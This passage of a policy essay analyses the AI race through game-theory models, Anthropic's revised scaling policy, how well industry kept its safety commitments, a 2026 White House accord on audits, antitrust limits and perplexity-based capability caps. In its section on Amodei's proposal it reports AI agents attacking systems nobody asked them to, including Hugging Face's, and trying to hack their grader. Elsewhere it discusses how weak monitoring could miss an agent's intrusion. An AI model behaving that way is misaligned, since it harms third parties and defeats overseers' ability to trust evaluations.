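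Governments might have more reason to stop than companies do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or observe a moratorium on superintelligence. A racer's system is safe 85% of the time. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W measures the advantage of winning. If both pause and are equally likely to win, each gets 1 − W/2 on average. Assuming a disaster is worth 0, even a certain win by racing would be worth only 0.85 on average, so neither country gains by breaking a joint moratorium if W is below 0.3. This argument fails if each side thinks losing would be almost as bad as a disaster.

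The models differ mainly on whether restraint by one party changes what the other does. Theory alone cannot establish this, or how dangerous the technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the degree of danger determines whether pacing is possible at all. Two developers with different estimates of the danger might therefore believe they are in different games, and only the more worried one would wait.

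### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan's model gives the most detailed estimate of the difference between acting alone and acting together. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

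A lab in this model accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, roughly the monthly risks added together, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is their monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's other settings, the minimum is about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule slowed all the labs equally, no lab would lose ground to a rival and the labs would take into account the danger to each other, so the minimum would be only r, or 0.25 percentage points.

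Racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab adopts the same restraint, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace wouldn't last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

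Better safety work is also less effective than it looks if nothing limits speed. In Gan's model, when every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing labs move faster in response, so the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and set the strength of competition to match, so the model is not evidence that real competition is that strong. If the risk at full speed were 25%, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4%, but competition for the prize would explain less of the difference. The direction of the main result seems more reliable than its size, because it follows from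 rivals continuing to advance while one lab waits.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns knowing that a rival is close rather than having its discoveries. But real companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

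### Pledges that depend on other companies

A developer can reduce the risk of being undercut by making its pledge conditional on others keeping theirs. In the game with penalties, suppose a pacing developer may resume racing as soon as it detects a cheat, which raises its payoff from 1 to 1.5 when the rival races. It then needs to be only 50% confident that the others will pace, instead of 67%. It must be able to resume quickly, because a right to resume a year later may be worth very little in a fast race.

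Treaties often use a minimum-participation clause, under which nobody has to comply until enough parties have joined. This makes signing safer, because a developer doesn't end up slowing down alone. The threshold is difficult to choose. Suppose each of six developers is independently 90% likely to sign. A clause that requires all six has a 53% chance of taking effect, whereas one that requires at least five has an 89% chance. Requiring all six gives each developer a veto, as unanimity does in a standards committee, but if five are enough, the signatories must be willing to slow down while one rival doesn't.

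Even after enough companies join a code, it still needs a way to stop them from cheating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2021) studies this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Punishing every developer that takes risks can leave society worse off, because some fast development is worth the risk. The paper instead models a system in which developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and only those that break the promise are punished. In short races, this led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario considered, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing.

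This result supports voluntary pledges that carry penalties, but few AI pledges do. It also applies best to risks that fall mainly on whoever takes them. In the earlier model this work builds on, from *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019), a developer that ignores safety bears the risk itself. If a catastrophe would also hit careful developers, leaving anyone outside the agreement is more dangerous.

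### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required matching safeguards if a model reached a set level of dangerous capability, and the company committed to pause training and deployment if it couldn't provide them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the commitment to pause.

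The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised a public report on its overall level of risk every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

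An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can.
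- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second works like a full-participation clause, since one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. "Highly capable" is also a demanding condition, met only by models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security.

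Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision in its announcement. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so their results gave only weak support for joint action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

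Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the old rules distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so staff were under great pressure to find that it hadn't, though he didn't think they had made unreasonable calls. Any rule has this weakness if it relies on a company to measure the danger and penalizes the company for finding it. An outside evaluator would be a more direct remedy than removing the penalty.

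Karnofsky also denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the terms of the example, such a company prefers racing even when everyone else paces, and does not prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If he was right, Anthropic's condition about all competitors may never be met, though he allowed that the situation could change.

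A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Others objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's escape clause covered only an extreme emergency in 2023. The second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

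Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, thought it better to admit this constraint than to retain a promise Anthropic wouldn't honour. They still worried that other developers would copy the retreat without the new reports. They also noticed a change that matters a great deal in an assurance game. The old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals didn't match them. The new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

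If two developers adopt the old kind of rule, both start with strong safeguards and neither has a reason to weaken them. If both adopt the new kind, each may wait for the other to move first, even though both would prefer strong safeguards. The starting point can determine the outcome, much as a default setting did for face recognition. Anthropic's case for changing the starting point depends on rivals not matching the higher standard anyway. That was a reasonable expectation in early 2026, but it is hard to test once the standard is gone.

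The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the competitor commitments. Since April the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) described on its policy page as a clarification. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Outside the cases in the appendix, Anthropic's policy leaves that decision to the company.

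### Does safety also sell?

These models may exaggerate the race, because customers, employees and investors can reward a careful company. Amodei argues that this creates a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

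A large enough reward for safety would end the dilemma. In the original game, with no penalties, a company's payoff is always 1 lower if it paces than if it races. If pacing brought in customers and recruits worth more than 1, the company would pace whatever its rivals did.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the opposite risk, that customers will punish carelessness. Developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but the public may find out that one is unsafe and stop using its products. Suppose a developer with one careful rival doubles its speed by cutting corners. Its market share rises from a half to two-thirds, but if the chance of exposure is above 25%, its average income from the market is lower than if it had stayed careful. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and any large prize for finishing first, both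 of which favour the careless developer.

Gan's model leaves out income from customers, so safety may still be profitable. But customers are more able to reward some kinds of safety than others. A bank may pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, whereas a lab that delays a more capable model has nothing new to sell. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who aren't the lab's customers.

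Anthropic's conduct also suggests that safety doesn't always pay for itself. The company found its existing safeguards affordable, and several rivals adopted similar ones, but it concluded that it couldn't promise the most expensive ones alone. Amodei also says the company has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objects that by building frontier models, partly to influence the rest of the industry, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safeguards. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's best practices far from adequate. Someone who thinks existing safeguards are nearly good enough could reasonably disagree. But market rewards mostly encourage precautions that cost little or improve the product, and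 a long delay usually does neither.

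## Safety commitments AI developers have signed, and how well they kept them

AI developers that would not slow down alone have still been quick to sign joint safety commitments with governments. Seven companies made the first set at the White House in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sixteen made a second set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump about a week after the conversation that reportedly started it. By contrast, the negotiators of the mobile app code needed a year to agree on the short notice it called for.

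One explanation is that the AI commitments left out whatever the companies would have fought over, and that the critics who would have raised those issues took no part in the negotiations. If so, the companies should have found the commitments as easy to keep as to sign, but their record of keeping them is mixed.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate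 change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House commitments were three pages long and created no way to monitor the companies. The companies intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that their scope changed. The July version covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that never overtook the leaders would have promised very little. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

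Each company that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025 (text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework had to define thresholds of intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds.

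As written, this was stricter than anything in the privacy codes. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its government only "as appropriate", and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion, and blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

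The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven companies at zero and none with full marks, the average cannot be above 21%.) Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label.

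Companies get no credit for anything they don't disclose, which is harsh on some of them. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. The 17% therefore reflects how little the companies disclosed and may understate how well they protected their models. The scoring is generous in other places. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

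It's also unclear whether signing changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six July signatories took the top six places, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

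### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Governments already had some reason to doubt promises made at summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by a set date. Several did so in the week of the French summit. Shortly afterwards, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise.

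By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Six had published none, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen signatories had done what they promised.

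A published framework can still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers accept that a young field will score badly against industries with decades of practice. But they also found the commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word, which is harder to excuse. This vagueness also makes a hidden deadlock hard to rule out.

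### What happened to the promise to stop

The promise not to develop a model above a danger threshold did not constrain developers until a model came close to that threshold. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some, including Anthropic in February, had made pausing conditional on what competitors did.

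For the Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, like American university grades. The table shows the results alongside each company's record on the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Score | Grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | yes | yes |
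| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | yes | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | yes | yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | yes | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | no | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | yes | no |

Whether a company signed predicts very little about its score. Z.ai, which signed, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral signed but scored below DeepSeek, which did not. Companies with a framework mostly scored better, partly because frameworks are one of the six areas the experts graded. The exception is xAI, which published a framework but had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

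These grades measure how adequate the experts thought each company's safety work was, which is a higher standard than whether it kept its promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. The institute also could not verify the companies' statements about themselves. The weakening of the pause pledges is less a matter of opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

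The prospect of legal duties seems to have had more effect than the original promise. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

### A more specific plan collapses

In May 2026 the Trump administration drafted an executive order inviting companies to give federal agencies access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release, so that officials could look for dangerous abilities. The scheme was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out licensing. Some companies still wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

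Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already travelling to Washington. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* describes press reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called him to object. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk denied it and that Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation. Sacks had reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice.

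The administration continued talking to the largest companies, meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the government kept the rulebook private. By early September officials were considering two designs for an AI regulator, both of which industry would have run. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the proposal.

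### The White House accord

The accord reportedly grew out of a conversation about AI regulation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles the companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

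Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, compares this with a Politico account based on five people familiar with the meeting, who also described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. But two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The sources are unnamed and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but the two accounts agree on the main points.

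Trump and the executives met over lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. The meeting produced a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it along with Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either. Microsoft and Amazon had signed voluntary commitments in both 2023 and 2024, so they had no general objection to them.

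Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
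3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". It contains no penalties and at first had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding".

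The accord probably required some companies to do something new. In July the Future of Life Institute had advised Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange independent audits of their safety frameworks, and it had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic's framework already committed it to third-party audits, so the accord required less change there.

All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia signed later. The accord is stricter than those commitments on outside evaluation, since it requires companies to have an outside assessor, while at Seoul they promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It is weaker in that none of its four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop.

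### What the December meeting settled

On 3 December, nine weeks after the lunch, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set some dates. (CNA carries the White House's list of the companies, in which SpaceX takes the place of xAI.)

| Layer | Date set in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum has to be |
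| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what they may see and who reads their findings |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What happens if the company doesn't fix a problem |

The accord's dates let outsiders check some of its promises, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. It will be much harder to tell whether the audit is meaningful. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer plans to have monitors review 1% of what its AI agents do, an auditor who confirms that they review 1% could report that the control works, even if the other 99% includes an agent breaking into another company's network.

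An auditor with a common standard could instead ask whether 1% is enough. The signatories may write such a standard in their regular meetings, but they haven't agreed to let anyone else approve it. Without a standard, companies are also hard to compare, because a developer with demanding controls might fail an audit that a careless one would pass.

The internal team has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute had criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisory group, and found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' approval. Both companies could satisfy the accord's second layer without changing these arrangements.

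The four layers also don't require a company to report to the government or the public. By contrast, California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Under the accord, a company that learned of such an incident from its auditor would have to tell only a committee of its own board.

### Why agreement came so quickly

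The 2026 record fits the idea that the companies agreed quickly because they left out disputed terms. The May order, which contained a number that some of them disliked, collapsed, but they signed the accord, which had no such number, within days of seeing a draft. Amodei and other executives had been calling for slower development, yet the four layers don't limit its speed. The comparison is imperfect because the order was a government policy that Trump could cancel alone, and some of its opponents feared what it might become more than what it required.

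The absence of critics explains less, and probably affects what a text contains more than how long it takes to write. Most of the people who would have demanded stronger terms had no part in drafting the accord, but the facial recognition talks went on for another year after the advocates had left. Consumer groups had no veto over the May order either. In the EU, critics helped draft the code but could not stop it.

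The AI commitments also had no consensus rule like the one for Do Not Track, so the other companies signed the accord without Microsoft and Amazon. Not requiring consensus makes agreement much easier, but it would be a serious weakness in a pledge to slow down, which could fail if one strong competitor stayed out.

The Seoul commitments fit the explanation less well. Sixteen companies were able to accept a very demanding term, the promise to stop, because each would set its own threshold later and no model had yet reached one. Instead of leaving the disputed term out, the Seoul talks postponed the dispute. It returned in 2026, when the leading developers decided that they would not necessarily pause if their rivals carried on.

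### Arguments over the accord

Supporters can point to how fast the technology is changing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Johnson told reporters the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete". Companies that meet regularly can update their standards faster than Congress can amend a law, but they can also lower them. The Seoul commitments had the same flexibility, and four companies used it to weaken their pause pledges. The Seoul text required them to explain such changes in public, but the accord's four layers contain no similar duty. The companies could agree to publish their minimum standards and give notice before relaxing them, and still keep most of the flexibility.

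Another argument is that a public promise has some legal force, since the FTC can pursue a company for deceiving consumers. That is an advantage over a private understanding. But it works much better for plain facts, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, than for a promise of "robust" controls, which a regulator would struggle to prove false. The administration may also not be eager to bring such cases. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with the misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

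Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but found that it left questions unanswered. The companies had also presented the 2023 commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Three years later, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. That history gives little reason to expect the accord to lead to a federal law soon.

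Still, voluntary steps have led to binding rules elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that new laws increasingly make safety frameworks, which companies began publishing voluntarily, part of their reporting requirements. The accord could follow the same path if a state required the audits companies have already agreed to. Legislators would then find it easier to answer the objection that audits are impractical.

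The main criticism is that the companies will police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. An audit might expose a failure, but a company with a rival close behind still has the same reasons to skimp on safety.

Trump answered that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models. This is only partly true, since OpenAI and Anthropic had let government testers examine theirs by the end of 2024. A better defence is that critics are comparing the accord with a federal law that was not available in 2026. Audits chosen by the companies may be better than no audits, especially at xAI. But the accord could make a law less likely if legislators conclude from it that the companies have dealt with the problem. It is too early to know whether that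 will happen.

Critics can also object that the public had no say, since executives circulated the draft among themselves and the six companies that signed will write the future standards. One reply is that an elected president represented the public by signing the accord, and his officials reportedly helped to write it. The facial recognition document from the privacy talks also suggests that inviting advocacy groups does not guarantee a stronger text. But the advocates at those talks could see what the companies refused to accept and tell people about it. People outside the accord will know much less unless the companies publish their auditors' findings, which the dates set in December do not require.

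## The 2026 talks on slowing AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and several of his rivals agreed with him. Since then the companies have made much less progress on deciding what to limit, how to measure it and who would enforce the limit. American law also restricts what they can agree on among themselves.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work.

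Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

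Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wanted to gain perhaps a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, without halting training, and to spend that time on alignment. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's statement did not commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg's main contribution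 that month was the White House accord, which does not address the speed of AI development.

The only term that two companies accepted within days was the one on evaluators, which a company can adopt without waiting for anyone else. The second step requires competitors to hold back together.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that they harmed competition. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

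Suppose three developers each release a new model every four months, then agree to release one every eight months instead. Their customers get half as many new models, while each developer saves money and none falls behind the others. A court might find this agreement hard to distinguish from that of a cartel that restricts output to protect its members' profits.

Good intentions may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress. Developers who told a court that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

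An agreement can also create legal trouble if it covers research and not sales. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The car makers were accused of delaying a technology that protected people, whereas AI developers would be delaying one they consider dangerous. The moral difference is important, but a judge who followed the engineers' case might give it little weight.

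A friendly administration could decline to prosecute, but customers and competitors can still sue and recover three times their losses. Having officials at the talks doesn't solve the problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials knew of it and went along.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of much of what Amodei proposed. A company can invite evaluators in, publish its safety research or delay its own model without making an agreement with a rival. Competitors may also lobby Congress together for a law that would slow all of them, because the courts protect joint petitions to government. Companies that obey a limit set by statute are not conspiring by doing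 so.

Pledges that depend on what competitors do work best against a race, but they are also the riskiest under antitrust law. A developer in an assurance game wants such promises from the others before it holds back, but the more clearly each promise depends on the others, the more the promises look like an agreement. Separate announcements are safer, but courts can still infer an agreement from conduct, and the FTC has brought cases against companies that publicly invited competitors to collude.

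An exemption could remove this risk, but it would need to be narrow, because executives allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily go on to discuss prices. Congress could limit the exemption to discussions of safety thresholds and require that a government official attend and that the minutes be published.

### What would the limit measure?

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards success. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining.

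To calculate it, researchers show the model text that it did not see in training. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e raised to that number. If a model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss".

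OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 in log-perplexity, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He therefore prefers perplexity to tests of particular skills, since nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of.

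He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included the idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Its second is that a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reproduces a post in which Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details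 would matter a lot.

Pachocki conceded four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses progress made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability.

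OpenAI's published scores are hard to compare with other developers' scores because they come from tests on its own internal code, which competitors can't see. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different developers' scores are not directly comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. An outside evaluator could fix part of this by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the score per character instead of per token. A developer that trained mostly on computer code would still do unusually well on code, so the choice of text would also have to be negotiated.

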